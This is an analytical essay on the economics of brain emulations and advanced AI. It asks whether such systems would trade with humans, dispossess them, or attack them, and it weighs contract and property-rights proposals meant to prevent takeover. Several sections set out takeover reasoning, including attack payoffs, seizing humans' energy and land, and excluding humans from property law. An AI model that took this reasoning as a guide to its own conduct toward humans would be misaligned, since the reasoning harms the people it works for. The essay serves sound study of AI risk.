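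Suppose an emulation can write 10 reports or make 20 repairs in an hour of its own time, and a human can write 1 report or make 4 repairs. The emulation is better at both. But it gives up half a report for each repair it makes, while the human gives up only a quarter of a report, so the human has a comparative advantage in repairs.

Both can gain if the human does only repairs and the emulation gives, for example, 0.4 of a report for each repair. In an hour, the human makes 4 repairs and gets 1.6 reports for them, instead of the 1 report they could have written. The emulation would have needed 12 minutes to make those repairs. It can write 2 reports in that time, so it gains 0.4 of a report after giving the human 1.6.

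The emulation hires the human only because its own time is scarce. Copying removes that scarcity.

### What copying does to wages

Suppose the hardware, power and cooling for an emulation cost $0.10 per hour of its thought. As long as emulations doing repair work earned more than that, employers would keep adding copies. The extra repairs would push down the price of a repair until each emulation earned little more than it cost to run.

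Once an emulation's labor costs $0.10 an hour, a repair costs $0.005, because an emulation makes 20 of them in an hour. Nobody would pay a human more than that per repair, so a human who makes 4 an hour can earn at most $0.02 an hour. Writing reports would bring in only $0.01. The human still has a comparative advantage in repairs, but they don't pay enough to live on.

The result holds even if wages don't fall all the way to the cost of running an emulation. If emulations earned four times that cost, the top of Hanson's range, the human would get $0.08. Limits on copying could keep wages higher, but Hanson thinks they would require strong global coordination and a lot of surveillance.

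Cheap copies also leave the human with the whole benefit of specializing and emulations with none, because a buyer now pays $0.005 for a repair whether a human or an emulation makes it. Even a human who worked for nothing would save emulations only $0.02 an hour, so that is the most they could lose if the human disappeared.

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a similar result for a whole economy. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that computers can do all valuable work if they have enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. In the long run, a worker's wage is then at most

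W = A × CEU

Here CEU (compute-equivalent units) is the computing power needed to replace the worker at whichever task requires the most, and A is the value of what one unit of computing power produces. In the example, replacing an hour of human repairs takes a fifth of an emulation-hour, which is worth $0.02 at $0.10 per emulation-hour. Restrepo notes that when one side is very large, comparative advantage doesn't make each side specialize completely. The large side makes both goods and sets their relative price.

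The model isn't about emulations, but a working emulation would largely satisfy its main assumption by showing that a known amount of computing power could do a person's mental work.

Restrepo expects some work to stay with humans forever because automating it isn't worth the computing power. Fortune (2026) reported this as the claim that most jobs aren't important enough to bother replacing. This would do little to protect wages, because employers would leave such work to humans only while humans charged less than the computing would cost.

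Human labor would still be valuable at first. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second and that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. If an emulation needed no more than a brain does, which is optimistic, those computers could run 1,000 to 100,000 emulations. Matching 8 billion humans would take 16 to 23 doublings of computing power. If computing power doubled every month, as the economy does in Hanson's scenario, that would take less than two years.

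Restrepo nevertheless expects human wages to end up higher on average than before, even as labor's share of all income falls toward zero. This seems to conflict with a wage of $0.02, but his model has only two scarce inputs, human labor and computing power. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a published reply, point out that materials, space and energy may be scarce as well. They also doubt that workers would gain from a move from today's partial automation to full automation. Emulations would bid for the same land and energy that humans live on, so a human's wage might buy more computing than ever but not enough food.

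### Trading with humans or taking what they have

According to the theorem of comparative advantage, trade leaves neither side worse off than no trade, provided each side keeps its land, tools and freedom either way. The theorem doesn't cover a third option, in which the stronger side takes what the weaker side has.

Suppose the land, food and energy that a human uses would be worth $0.25 an hour to emulations. They gain at most $0.02 an hour by trading with that human, so T in the decision rule for attack can be no higher than $0.02. They would gain $0.25 an hour, minus the cost of the attack, by taking the resources. To be worth $0.25 an hour as a worker, the human would have to make 50 repairs an hour, two and a half times as many as an emulation makes.

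The $0.25 is an assumption, and if the resources were worth only $0.01 an hour, trade would be the better option. But there is some reason to expect the resources to be worth much more than the trade. Hanson thinks the most efficient emulation hardware would use much less energy than a human brain running at the same speed, and the brain uses only about a fifth of the body's energy. The energy that keeps one human alive could therefore run at least five emulations, each a better worker than the human.

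Humans could not live on a wage of $0.02 an hour, so they would need to own enough property to live on, and that property would be worth taking.

Emulations would gain little by taking humans' resources, though, compared with the size of their own economy. At $0.25 an hour each, 8 billion humans use resources worth $2 billion an hour. Running a trillion emulations at human speed would cost $100 billion an hour, so taking everything humans live on would free up resources worth only 2% of that. At 1,000 times human speed, the figure falls to 0.002%. Humans would own other things too, but emulations might reasonably decide that taking it all wasn't worth much risk or trouble. If so, having little worth taking would protect humans more than anything they sold.

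### How contracts could make trade the better choice

The most developed argument that trade could prevent conflict concerns artificial intelligence in general. In the law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue.

Salib and Goldstein consider AI systems that can plan ahead and whose goals conflict with human goals. They assume these systems have some chance of defeating humans but could not do it easily. Under current law such a system is property, and its owner can delete it. In their model, each side can either attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently, or leave the other alone. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because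 each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had.

Humans and emulations couldn't secure peace by signing a treaty, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small deals. Without enforcement, a buyer who takes the goods and doesn't pay gets a payoff of 5 and the seller gets nothing, so they don't trade and each gets 1. If a court makes cheats pay, both keep their promises and each gets 3.

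Each trade gains a side 3 and an attack gains it 5,000, but the two sides can trade repeatedly and attack only once. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001. If both expect to make at least that many, trade is the better choice for both. Peace still depends on trust, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. Salib and Goldstein think that granting the rights early would help show that humans intended to trade.

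Their calculation weights later and earlier gains equally. They write that discounting later gains would generally only mean that more deals were needed, but this is true only if the discount is very slight. As in the decision rule for attack, an endless series of deals is worth 3/(1 − d), where d is now the weight of each deal relative to the one before. This exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. With one deal a week, the two sides could discount the future by no more than about 3% a year. In an economy where investments doubled every month, they would need a deal about every 37 minutes. The problem would disappear if the gains from each deal grew as fast as the economy, but in Restrepo's model human wages stop growing.

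### Whether human labor would keep its value

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the argument fails if humans have nothing to offer. Trade in resources alone would keep the peace only until humans had traded them away, so the argument depends on human labor staying valuable. They give two main reasons to think it could stay valuable for a long time.

AI systems might still gain from trading with humans because humans may remain better at some tasks. Robots may be clumsy at delicate work, and AI systems sometimes fail at things they seem likely to do well. Comparative advantage could make trade worthwhile even for an AI that is better than humans at everything, including looking after its own computers. If such an AI cared only about finding prime numbers and was short of chips, each hour of chip time spent steering a maintenance robot would be an hour not spent on primes. It might therefore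 hire humans to do the maintenance and pay them with something it can make easily, such as a vaccine formula. If the AI became more capable, its chip time would become more valuable, and it would gain more from the deal.

This works only if the AI is short of something that humans don't use. If energy were the scarce resource, an AI that did the maintenance more efficiently than humans would do it itself. Salib and Goldstein say it would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark."

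Emulations look closer to the bad case. Hanson expects them to spend about as much on energy and cooling as on renting hardware. Chips might be the main shortage at first, but factories can make more, and both factories and chips need land and energy.

Humans are also less likely to keep an advantage at some tasks over emulations than over other kinds of AI, which might have strange gaps in their abilities because they learned to think differently. An emulation would start with its original's skills and lack only a body, so humans would have an advantage only in physical work, and only until somebody built good enough robots.

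Salib and Goldstein's proposal fits emulations worst on copying, which is the basis of the economy in Hanson's scenario. They would deny AI systems the right to reproduce freely, because copies could soon outnumber humans and coordinate against them, and contracts might then stop protecting anybody. They would also deny AI systems broad privacy and the right to improve themselves. An emulation would remember having had children, privacy and an education, so these limits would be harder to defend than for other AI systems and could themselves cause resentment.

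The legal part of the proposal suits emulations better. An emulation would already know what a contract is and might remember signing a lease. Rights to property and wages would also give it less reason to rebel early on, when humans owned the hardware and still had plenty to sell.

But those rights could help emulations stop needing humans. Salib and Goldstein say their proposal could increase the danger if a moderately powerful AI used its earnings to become strong enough that it no longer feared or needed humans. They would try to prevent this by legally limiting how AI systems use their wealth. In a LessWrong discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a reader asked whether AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. The reply was that this would depend partly on whether humans kept an advantage in producing something.

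The reply also mentioned cost disease, in which work that machines can't speed up takes a growing share of spending as everything else gets cheaper. This has helped many human workers, but it depends on nobody else being able to do their work, and emulations could do most of it.

### Objections from the podcast AXRP

In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), the host, Daniel Filan, objected that people can have a comparative advantage and still earn too little to live on. Salib agreed, saying that if far too many people could do the available work, competition would push their pay almost to zero and everybody would die.

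Filan also suggested that a very advanced AI might find it harder to explain a job to a human than to do it. Emulations would have less trouble explaining because they would think much as humans do, although a very fast one might lose patience.

Filan's most serious objection was that both sides might foresee that trade will soon stop being worthwhile. They may then expect a fight at that point, which gives whichever side is growing weaker a reason to attack now. Salib accepted that the model would fail in that case. The model requires both sides to believe that profitable trade could go on indefinitely, or at least not to know when it will end.

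Emulations could easily foresee the end of trade, since economists have already published the reasoning. Humans would be the side growing weaker, so they might attack first, by switching off emulations while they still could. How much warning humans had would depend on which technology came last. Hanson thinks people would see emulations coming if the last missing piece was faster computers, but would be taken by surprise if it was good models of brain cells. A slow, expected transition would give humans more years of useful trade and more time to buy assets, but it would also give both sides longer to plan an attack.

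Salib gave the example of the United States, which could seize Guatemala's natural resources without much military resistance but buys Guatemalan coffee instead, because seizure is costly and trade brings continuing gains. This is a fair case of restraint, but Guatemalans grow the coffee, and an invader would still need people to grow it. Emulations with good robots would not need humans to grow anything.

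The damage that fighting would do can also restrain both sides. Salib and Goldstein describe a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% from the war, so both should prefer any settlement that gives them more. But if emulations were certain to win a war that destroyed 5% of everything, they would expect to keep 95%, so humans could bargain for at most 5%. That might be plenty in a rich enough world, but humans could bargain for it only if they were able to do that damage. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. Emulations would need those chips to stay alive as their hardware wore out, so the system might deter them, or it might give them a reason to attack it first.

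### What humans might still supply

Even if ordinary human labor became worthless, humans might still have something emulations wanted. Having it would protect humans only if emulations needed the humans themselves and could not just take it.

Work that people value because a human does it passes this test. Thompson and colleagues give the example of professional sport, which audiences value for its human struggle and achievement. Restrepo doubts that such preferences extend far. He asks whether people would insist on a human therapist, or keep a sick child from the best available treatment, if a computer did the job far better.

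Emulations might value human work, such as sport, more than other artificial minds would, because they would remember being human and following human players. But emulated athletes can struggle too, and emulations that had never known the human world might prefer to watch other emulations.

On the earlier figures, a trillion emulations running at human speed could provide the $0.25 an hour for every human by spending an amount equal to 2% of their running costs. But emulations whose wages barely covered their hardware would have little to spare. The money would also probably go to very few people. A football match, for example, needs 22 players however many emulations watch it. Demand of this kind could make some humans rich and give emulations no reason to care what happened to the rest.

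Emulations might also want biological data, including scans of new people. Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain and to be of people at the height of their careers, and later scans to be of young people who can still learn easily. Because emulated minds grow inflexible with experience, young humans might stay useful until emulations found another way to make new minds. But emulations would need each human only until the scan was finished. They might also need few people, since Hanson expects most wages to go to only about 1,000 clans. This could give them a reason to preserve the human species but not to protect most humans.

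Emulations that want human-owned land need only the land, not its owners. An emulation that rented land might, like the indebted farmers of the Pale of Settlement, escape its payments by killing its landlord, even though renting looks safer for humans than selling because it provides a continuing income.

Emulations would also gain little from most human-owned capital once they had enough of their own. Human investors might still be useful for choosing good projects, until emulations chose better ones. After that, trade would give emulations no reason to protect owners who do no work, so that protection would have to come from the law.

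### Losing ground without an attack

Humans could also lose most of what they had without anybody seizing it. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them, for example as workers and taxpayers. If machines took over those roles, institutions would have less reason to serve people, and human influence could gradually fade. Thompson and colleagues are concerned that the owners of AI companies could gain overwhelming political power. Workers might then receive less than the market value of their work, and might need income transfers to live decently.

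If emulations paid nearly all the taxes, a government would have good reason to plan for them, even if humans had founded it and still held seats in it. It might tax land according to what emulations could earn from it. A human earning $0.02 an hour could not pay a tax based on a use worth $0.25, and would have to sell. The sale would be legal and the price might be generous, but once the money ran out, the former owner would have only labor to sell.

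## Whether shared property law would protect humans who no longer work

Once trade no longer gave emulations a reason to spare human owners, those owners would have to rely on emulations owning property too. This protection would not depend on emulations liking humans or needing anything from them.

### Why thieves might fear for their own property

The argument has three premises. Emulations rely on secure property themselves, since they save, rent hardware and sign contracts. If they took everything from humans, many emulations would wonder whether their own group might be next. Those emulations would then invest and cooperate less, so emulations would lose more from the theft than they gained.

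Hanson made an early version of the argument in 2009 in Overcoming Bias' *Prefer Law to Values*, after a workshop where most of the experts agreed that future robots must have the right values. He asked readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. Most would look for a place where their skills were in demand and theft and violence were low, rather than compare surveys of the inhabitants' values. Someone choosing a country to retire in would worry less about skills but just as much about theft. Humans among far more capable robots would be like that retiree, and Hanson thought they could prosper if the robots used "the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they used with humans.

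Overcoming Bias' *Seek Peace, Not Values* argues that people already use trade, contracts, law and treaties to keep peace with those who look and act differently, and that the two sides need only be similar enough to use these methods. Emulations would easily be similar enough, because they would remember using them. But humans would have to live with whatever emulations decided, unlike a retiree, who can choose a country and later leave it.

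The LessWrong post *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* begins with the idea that, at first glance, powerful creatures would take a human's property whenever it was worth more than the cost of stealing it plus anything the human might produce. This reasoning would not protect an idle human. Fear of being robbed next is a further deterrent, and it doesn't depend on what the victim can do. In *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, Hanson says that a robbery of humans would raise the question of who is next.

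The fear of losing everything in old age would not have to be very strong to deter emulations from seizing human property. If humans owned a tenth of all wealth and emulations seized it and divided it in proportion to what each already had, an extra ten percentage points of that risk would cancel the gain. A small group that kept all the proceeds would be harder to deter. If humans owned only 1% and the owners of a tenth of emulation wealth took it for themselves, the added risk would have to exceed nine percentage points to leave them worse off.

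### Alaska and war communism

The fullest version of the argument is about AI in general. *The case for AI property rights*, an essay by Guive Assadi last revised in January 2026, proposes letting AI systems earn wages and own property so that they have something to lose by rebelling. Assadi works for a company that sells training environments to AI labs. Salib and Goldstein's similar proposal depends on human labor staying valuable, but Assadi assumes that humans may eventually produce nothing and live on their investments.

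Assadi asks why the rest of the United States doesn't seize Alaska, where non-federal property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a civil war. Other Americans care about Alaskans, but Assadi thinks the biggest reason they hold back is that a total seizure would destroy trust in property everywhere.

The historical evidence comes from war communism in Russia (1918–1921), when the Bolsheviks nationalized industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and banned private trade. By Assadi's figures, industrial output fell by 80%, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40%.

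A world war and a civil war account for some of that collapse. The bigger problem with the comparison is that the Bolsheviks took property from the people who were doing the work. War communism is good evidence that people stop producing when the state takes what they produce, but much weaker evidence about what happens when a state robs only people who produce nothing. Idi Amin's expulsion of Uganda's South Asians is a closer comparison because it targeted a single group, but much of the damage presumably came from losing the merchants themselves. Emulations would not suffer a similar loss if they robbed humans who no longer work.

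In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an AXRP interview from February 2026, Filan objected that property rights are valuable because they help productive people coordinate and give them a reason to invest, so extending them to people who do nothing useful adds little. Filan added that Alaskans could put up a fight, and that other Americans can easily imagine being in their place. Assadi replied that weak groups, such as insurgents, often do a lot of damage before they lose, but relied mainly on the argument that others would fear losing their property next.

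### Growing old as an emulation

To explain that fear, Assadi imagined a future with humans at the bottom and three kinds of AI above them, A, B and C, in order of ability. If B and C rob the humans, A has reason to worry. Filan suggested that A might feel safe because it still worked, and everybody could draw the line between workers and idlers. Assadi answered that A would one day be idle too, while still owning what it had saved, and would then regret helping to establish that idlers have no rights.

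This protection depends on each kind of AI expecting something better to replace it. Filan asked what would restrain a final generation that nothing could surpass. Assadi thought even those AIs might hold back, because the lesser AIs who did much of the work could go on strike. Filan pointed out that the strongest AIs could kill the strikers and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, whereas Americans who conquered Alaska could not fill it with copies of themselves. Assadi answered that computers are easy to break, so the strikers could threaten to destroy their own. How well that threat would work depends on how heavily owners guard valuable computers, which nobody knows yet.

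The argument fits emulations better than it fits other AI. Assadi did not know whether AI systems would want to retire, and agreed with Filan that a company building one to work would prefer that it not want to. In Hanson's account, emulations would inherit mental aging along with the brain, so they would become obsolete even if technology stopped advancing. This would also happen soon, because at 1,000 times human speed a career of a subjective century takes about five weeks.

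Hanson estimates that the cost of running an emulation is proportional to its speed, so retirement at human speed would be cheap. For an emulation that worked at a thousand times human speed, a hundred years of retirement would cost as much as five weeks of work. Hanson expects the lifespan of slow retirees, like that of humans, to depend on how long emulation civilization stays stable. Emulations who planned to retire at slow speeds would therefore be natural allies of humans in keeping it stable.

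But many workers might not plan to retire at all. Hanson expects short-lived copies to do most of the work, and a copy that will end this afternoon has no retirement to protect, though it may care about the longer-lived emulation it came from. Workers who do plan to retire could still support taking from humans without fearing that they would be robbed in turn. A retired emulation uses so little that robbing it would hardly be worthwhile, whereas a human needs food, land and enough energy to run several emulations.

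### A rule that leaves out only humans

Emulations could make that expectation into law by allowing only software to own property. This would protect every emulation, working or retired. Everyone could easily tell whether they were software, and no emulation would ever lose the right to own property by becoming a biological human.

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, argues that AI systems could respect one another's property and ignore that of humans without contradiction. Similarly, nobody who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen concludes that the farmer steals from people. The page also argues that humans would soon be running a city even if its founding laws gave mice most of the property and all the big decisions.

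An emulation that remembered being human would find it harder to think of humans as hens or mice. Humans can also make promises and keep them. Assadi thinks people don't trade with ants mainly because ants can't understand an offer, and notes that Amazon doesn't rob a man selling ice cream on the beach, even though he could never understand its contracts and software. This suggests that humans could be much less sophisticated than emulations and still keep their property. But the ice cream seller has the same legal rights as Amazon's managers, and Amazon doesn't write the law. The danger for humans is that the law could change so that they no longer count as owners.

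Assadi responds to such a change with the example of Martin Niemöller, the German pastor who wrote the well-known lines about staying silent while the Nazis came for other people. Niemöller supported Hitler at first and accepted discrimination against Jews. He turned against the regime when it targeted Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. Assadi concludes that governments that remove one group's rights don't stop where their supporters expect.

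The lesson is sound, but the history also suggests that fear of being next protects the first victims only if other people feel it early. German Jews had lived under the same property law as everybody else, and many of their neighbors watched them lose its protection without feeling threatened. By the time Niemöller changed his mind, it was too late to help most of the victims.

Filan doubted that people feel it early even when they know the argument. For example, humans kill pigs even though a more powerful AI might someday treat humans by the same standard. Assadi replied that animals don't refrain from killing either, and that most people have never thought about being replaced by AI, whereas future AIs certainly will have. But Filan observed that most people who work on AI risk have thought about it and still eat meat.

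Hanson expects the 1,000 or so dominant clans to discriminate against less common ones. If the big clans dispossessed humans, members of small clans could reasonably suspect that they would lose their own property next. Whether their alarm helped humans would depend on how much useful work the small clans could withhold.

### Copies that can do without courts

The argument also assumes that emulations need property law to deal with one another. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes superorganisms that might not need it, which are groups of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Anyone could test a saved copy exhaustively by staging temptations and watching what its software does. New copies would share its loyalties and would agree to end after a short time, before experience changed them. Such copies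 could cooperate without any law.

Shulman thinks competition would favor these groups. They could save an emulation when it is most alert, run a fresh copy for each short task and delete it afterward, which might make them several times as productive. Where wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a much smaller advantage would let them outbid everyone else.

If Shulman is right, the parallel with retirement fails, because a member of a superorganism that expects deletion and is content with it has no savings to protect. Threats of damage would also deter less. Shulman imagines a war in which retaliation kills 90% of the attackers. Ordinary people would regard that as a catastrophe, but a superorganism could treat it as routine and replace the dead with new copies.

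Superorganisms that distrusted one another would still need a way to divide stolen property without fighting over it. Shulman suggests inspection teams with a copy from each side, which would watch for treaty violations and send only short, public messages. The teams would regularly return to a saved state so that no side could use what they had learned. Assadi doubts that AI systems could remove every obstacle to such agreements, because negotiators hide information and can't always bind themselves to a promise. Neural networks are hard to interpret, and a party could plant a flaw in any jointly built program for enforcing the agreement. Hanson expects emulations to read only the surface of one another's minds, so these doubts apply well to strangers. They apply much less to copies of one person, who know from their own experience how their partners think.

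It is uncertain how many people would accept such a life. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers on whether someone survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer toward the view that the person dies. Someone who thinks the person survives might still refuse to die for a sibling copy. But a few willing people would be enough, because anyone could copy them without limit.

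The same loyalty could protect humans. Shulman notes that a police force of matching copies might enforce a liberal democratic constitution as reliably as it would enforce a tyrant's rule, and recommends carefully selecting and testing the early emulations. But humans would then depend on the values of a few copied officers, and Hanson hoped law would make that kind of dependence unnecessary.

Assadi accepts that property rights offer little protection against a single AI, or a tightly coordinated group of them, that quickly outgrows everyone else. Largely for that reason, Assadi puts the chance of human extinction or enslavement at 5% to 10% even if AI systems get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

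### British settlers and the Tasmanians

The colonization of Tasmania is the hardest historical case for the argument. According to Assadi, rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost many technologies. Europeans arrived around 1800. Settlers and Tasmanians killed one another in scattered clashes until very few Tasmanians remained, and the colonists moved the survivors to a penal colony, where most died. Some descendants of Tasmanian women and seal hunters survived.

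Meanwhile the settlers went on buying, selling and inheriting land among themselves. They did not need to fear being dispossessed next, because everybody understood that this would happen only to Aboriginal Tasmanians.

Assadi points to two differences between the Tasmanian case and AI. The technological gap in Tasmania was enormous from the first meeting, while AI systems would draw ahead of humans gradually. The settlers and the Tasmanians had also never shared a legal system. This second difference applies well to emulations, since the first ones would remember human courts and hold their property under human law. The gap in ability would eventually grow very large, as Filan said, but Assadi expects the two sides to have shared a legal system for a long time by then.

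The Cherokees had gone some way toward sharing a system of property law with the United States. They had treaties with it, took up modern farming and adopted a similar government. Settlers invaded their land anyway, and Andrew Jackson's government forced the Cherokees west. Assadi blames racism and weak policing, and argues that the policy wasn't even in America's interest, because other tribes learned not to trust American promises, which made later wars worse.

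That cost came from other Native Americans, not from white landowners, who kept investing without fear that Jackson would remove them next. If emulations dispossessed all humans at once, no other group of humans would remain to impose such a cost. Filan also worried that one successful theft could lead to others, since each AI would then have less reason to hold back. Assadi found this somewhat concerning and hoped that AI systems would police one another, as the United States should have policed the settlers.

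Assadi is right that conquerors have seldom taken everything. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule, including Hyderabad's, which lost its lands only in 1948, after independence. The Mongols reportedly planned to kill the people of northern China and turn the country into pasture, until the adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them to let the Chinese keep working and to tax them. But his advice was good because the Chinese produced something to tax, whereas humans without jobs would have only their property.

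### Losing part of it

Emulations could also take some human property and leave the rest. Thomas Jefferson's policy was to press Native Americans to sell most of their land for plows and training, on the theory that modern farmers needed perhaps a tenth as much. Assadi considers the policy economically rational, though not necessarily just. An emulation government could offer humans compact housing and cheap manufactured food in exchange for most of the Earth's surface. Humans might live better than before, but they would have less to bargain with if a later government broke the deal, as Andrew Jackson's did.

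Taxes would alarm emulations less than confiscation, because they would already be paying some. In Hanson's scenario, humans could pay a heavy tax without becoming poor, though they would lose most of their share of the world's wealth. If their investments doubled every month and the government took 10% of the total each month, the investments would still be worth more than 1,100 times as much after a year, compared with 4,096 times without the tax.

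Rising prices could do more harm. If land rents doubled every month along with the economy, a pension fixed in money would after a year rent about a four-thousandth as much land as before, even though nobody had stolen anything or broken a contract. Retired emulations with savings in the same currency would suffer less because they would need very little space.

Humans could also lose property through new interpretations of old laws. In the chapter *Rules* of his book, Hanson notes that courts would probably come to picture an emulation when they asked what a "reasonable person" would believe or expect. A human who signed a contract that any reasonable emulation would have understood might have no defense. He also warns that emulation clans may be better than today's families at forming coalitions, so the law may need stronger protection from politics. Without it, a few big clans could legally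 shift costs onto humans year after year. Owners routinely put up with unwelcome taxes and rulings, so losses of this kind would give emulations little reason to fear for their own property.

### Which ties would be hard to cut

Hanson's advice to mix the institutions of humans and emulations makes most sense for institutions that emulations couldn't exclude humans from without putting themselves at risk. Ownership would be the strongest of these at first. Caplan remarked on Econlib that it would be strange to call subsistence farmers marginal if they owned 90% of the industrial world's assets. While humans owned most of the emulation economy, seizing their holdings would disrupt nearly every company, but the disruption would shrink as the human share fell.

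Mixing human and emulation money in the same funds would do little to hide the human money. Hanson expects emulations to be good at verifying identities and tracking property, so a fund could find its human investors and freeze their accounts. Western governments did much the same when they froze the Russian central bank's reserves but not other depositors' money.

Loans from emulations to humans could protect humans a little, because a lender loses money when a borrower dies in debt. But a lender that could take the borrower's land in place of repayment might gain from the death.

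A common pension law looks more promising. If humans and retired emulations drew their incomes under one rule for everyone who had stopped working, with the same trustees and courts, excluding humans would mean changing the rule that emulations relied on for their own retirement. A single amendment would be enough to exclude humans, but retired emulations and members of small clans would have good reason to oppose any amendment, in case the next one targeted them.

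Institutions that serve only humans would be the easiest to abolish, because emulations could close them without disrupting their own affairs. A human currency, a human court, a few reserved seats in parliament or a territory set aside for humans would therefore be weaker safeguards than they might appear. Such separation is likely if, as Hanson expects, most humans live far from the emulation cities.

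Humans would also need to avoid turning the division between themselves and emulations into a conflict. Assadi argues that denying AI systems rights would give them a common cause against humans, and cites Haiti, where the ruler ordered the killing of the remaining French in 1804, after the country's slaves had won their freedom. Emulations who remembered having rights as humans would probably resent losing them even more. Mixed institutions would therefore have to include emulations as full members from the start, while humans could still refuse.

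The hardest part would be writing common laws that people with bodies could live under. The laws would have to protect humans' need for farmland, breathable air and plenty of time to answer a summons, but every rule that names humans makes them easier to single out. Some rules could avoid this by naming the need instead. A law that gave slow thinkers longer to reply would also cover retired emulations, who would then have reason to defend it. But emulations wouldn't need farmland or clean air, so humans would have to defend the laws protecting these largely by themselves.

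## How faster minds weaken contact, trade and law

If a court gave a human 30 days to answer a summons, an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would wait 82 subjective years for the reply. The difference in speed would make friendship and trade harder too, although it would not always favor an attacker.

### Conversation at 1,000 times human speed

For an emulation running about 1,000 times faster than a human, an hour's talk with a human would last about 42 subjective days. People speak around 150 words a minute, so the emulation would wait nearly seven minutes for each word, and more than half an hour if the human paused for two seconds. Nobody could hold a conversation like that, so the emulation would have to slow down.

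Slowing down only partway might not work well. Hanson expects emulation speeds to clump into classes about eight times apart, so if one class ran at human speed, the next would run eight times faster. *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends* puts the usual gap between speakers at about 200 milliseconds. To an emulation running at eight times human speed, that gap would feel like 1.6 seconds, and shorter delays than that have made conversations worse in experiments.

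Pearson, West and colleagues (2008), in *The Fragility of Intergroup Relations*, asked 72 pairs of students to discuss the Iraq war or the 2004 presidential election by video for six minutes. For some pairs, the equipment delayed sound and picture by one second, and nobody noticed. In pairs of one White student and one Black or Latino student, the delay made people more anxious and less interested in their partner, apparently because they thought the partner was nervous. The delay did not have these effects when both students came from the same group. Only 29 pairs were mixed, so the result is tentative.

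People also tend to blame the speaker for a delay. *Why are you so slow?* (2014) reports two studies in which delays of up to 1.2 seconds did not change how people rated a telephone line, but long delays made the person at the other end seem less attentive and less conscientious. *Slow lies* (2021) found in 14 experiments with 7,565 people that slower answers seemed less sincere, both in small talk and in police interrogations.

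Unlike the students, an emulation would know why a human was slow, so it might make allowances. Friends also seem to tolerate long gaps better than strangers do. Delay would therefore do the most harm at first meetings, where new friendships have to start.

### What an emulation loses by slowing down

In an Overcoming Bias post on emulation speeds, Hanson expects emulations that talk often to humans to run at close to human speed. The hardware for this would cost very little, since an hour at human speed costs about as much as 3.6 seconds at 1,000 times that speed. Grace (2015) explains in *Time flies when robots rule the earth* that slowing down further keeps saving money until storing the emulation's memory becomes the main expense. Hanson's middle estimate for that point is around a ten-billionth of human speed, which is far slower than an emulation would run while talking with a human.

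For an emulation that slowed to human speed to talk with people, the much larger loss would be time with its peers. At full speed, a subjective week takes ten minutes. If the emulation wanted an hour with a human friend every subjective week, it would spend six-sevenths of its calendar time at human speed, and its colleagues would live through seven weeks for each of its own. An hour every subjective year would be more manageable, taking about a tenth of its calendar time, and its colleagues would be without it for six weeks a year.

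Some emulations might enjoy slowing down to spend time with humans, since Hanson expects slower and faster cultures to be exotic places to visit. But he expects faster minds to do better in negotiations, fill the top jobs and have higher status. If emulations that often slowed down missed decisions and promotions, the ones who befriended humans would tend to have the least influence. Hanson suggests, though, that a brief change of speed might not lower an emulation's status much.

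An emulation that stayed at human speed might be a loyal friend to humans, but it would soon have trouble keeping a job and be retired as well. If the economy doubled every month, emulations at 1,000 times human speed would experience each doubling as taking 83 years, which would give them time to finish a career before their work changed much. An emulation at human speed would experience the same changes in a month.

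### Sending a slower copy

A fast emulation could instead leave a copy of itself running at human speed. The copy would cost only a thousandth as much to run as the original, so even poor emulations might afford one. But the original would only hear about the human friends its copy made.

A reader of Hanson's post on Overcoming Bias suggested that emulations could talk to slower minds in a separate process, or make clones that later rejoin them, as in Greg Egan's science fiction. Another reply assumed that copies that had diverged could not be merged for an important period after emulations arrived. Until then, the original would have to rely on the copy's account of the contact. Research on a similar kind of indirect contact, merely knowing that someone in one's group has an outside friend, gives uneven results.

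The copy would also lose touch with the emulations it represents. The emulation it was copied from would retire after about five weeks. After a year, the copy would be like an ambassador who left home in the eleventh century and now reports to a modern government, and it would probably understand its human friends better than the emulations it represents.

Regular replacements would help, since each emulation could slow down for one calendar day and then return to full speed. During that day, 2.7 subjective years would pass for the emulations still running at full speed. Human diplomats accept postings of about that length, but the emulation would return with only one day's memories instead of years of experience.

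If scanning no longer destroyed the brain, living humans might send emulations of themselves as representatives, fast enough to follow a debate among emulations and argue for the humans' interests. But each emulation would live 2.7 years for every day of its human's life, and might soon care more about its own interests as an emulation.

### Keeping in touch by letter

Written messages let each side read and reply at its own speed. A human who answered within 20 minutes would keep the emulation waiting about two weeks, as it experiences time. Another reader pointed out that this is no worse than playing chess by mail.

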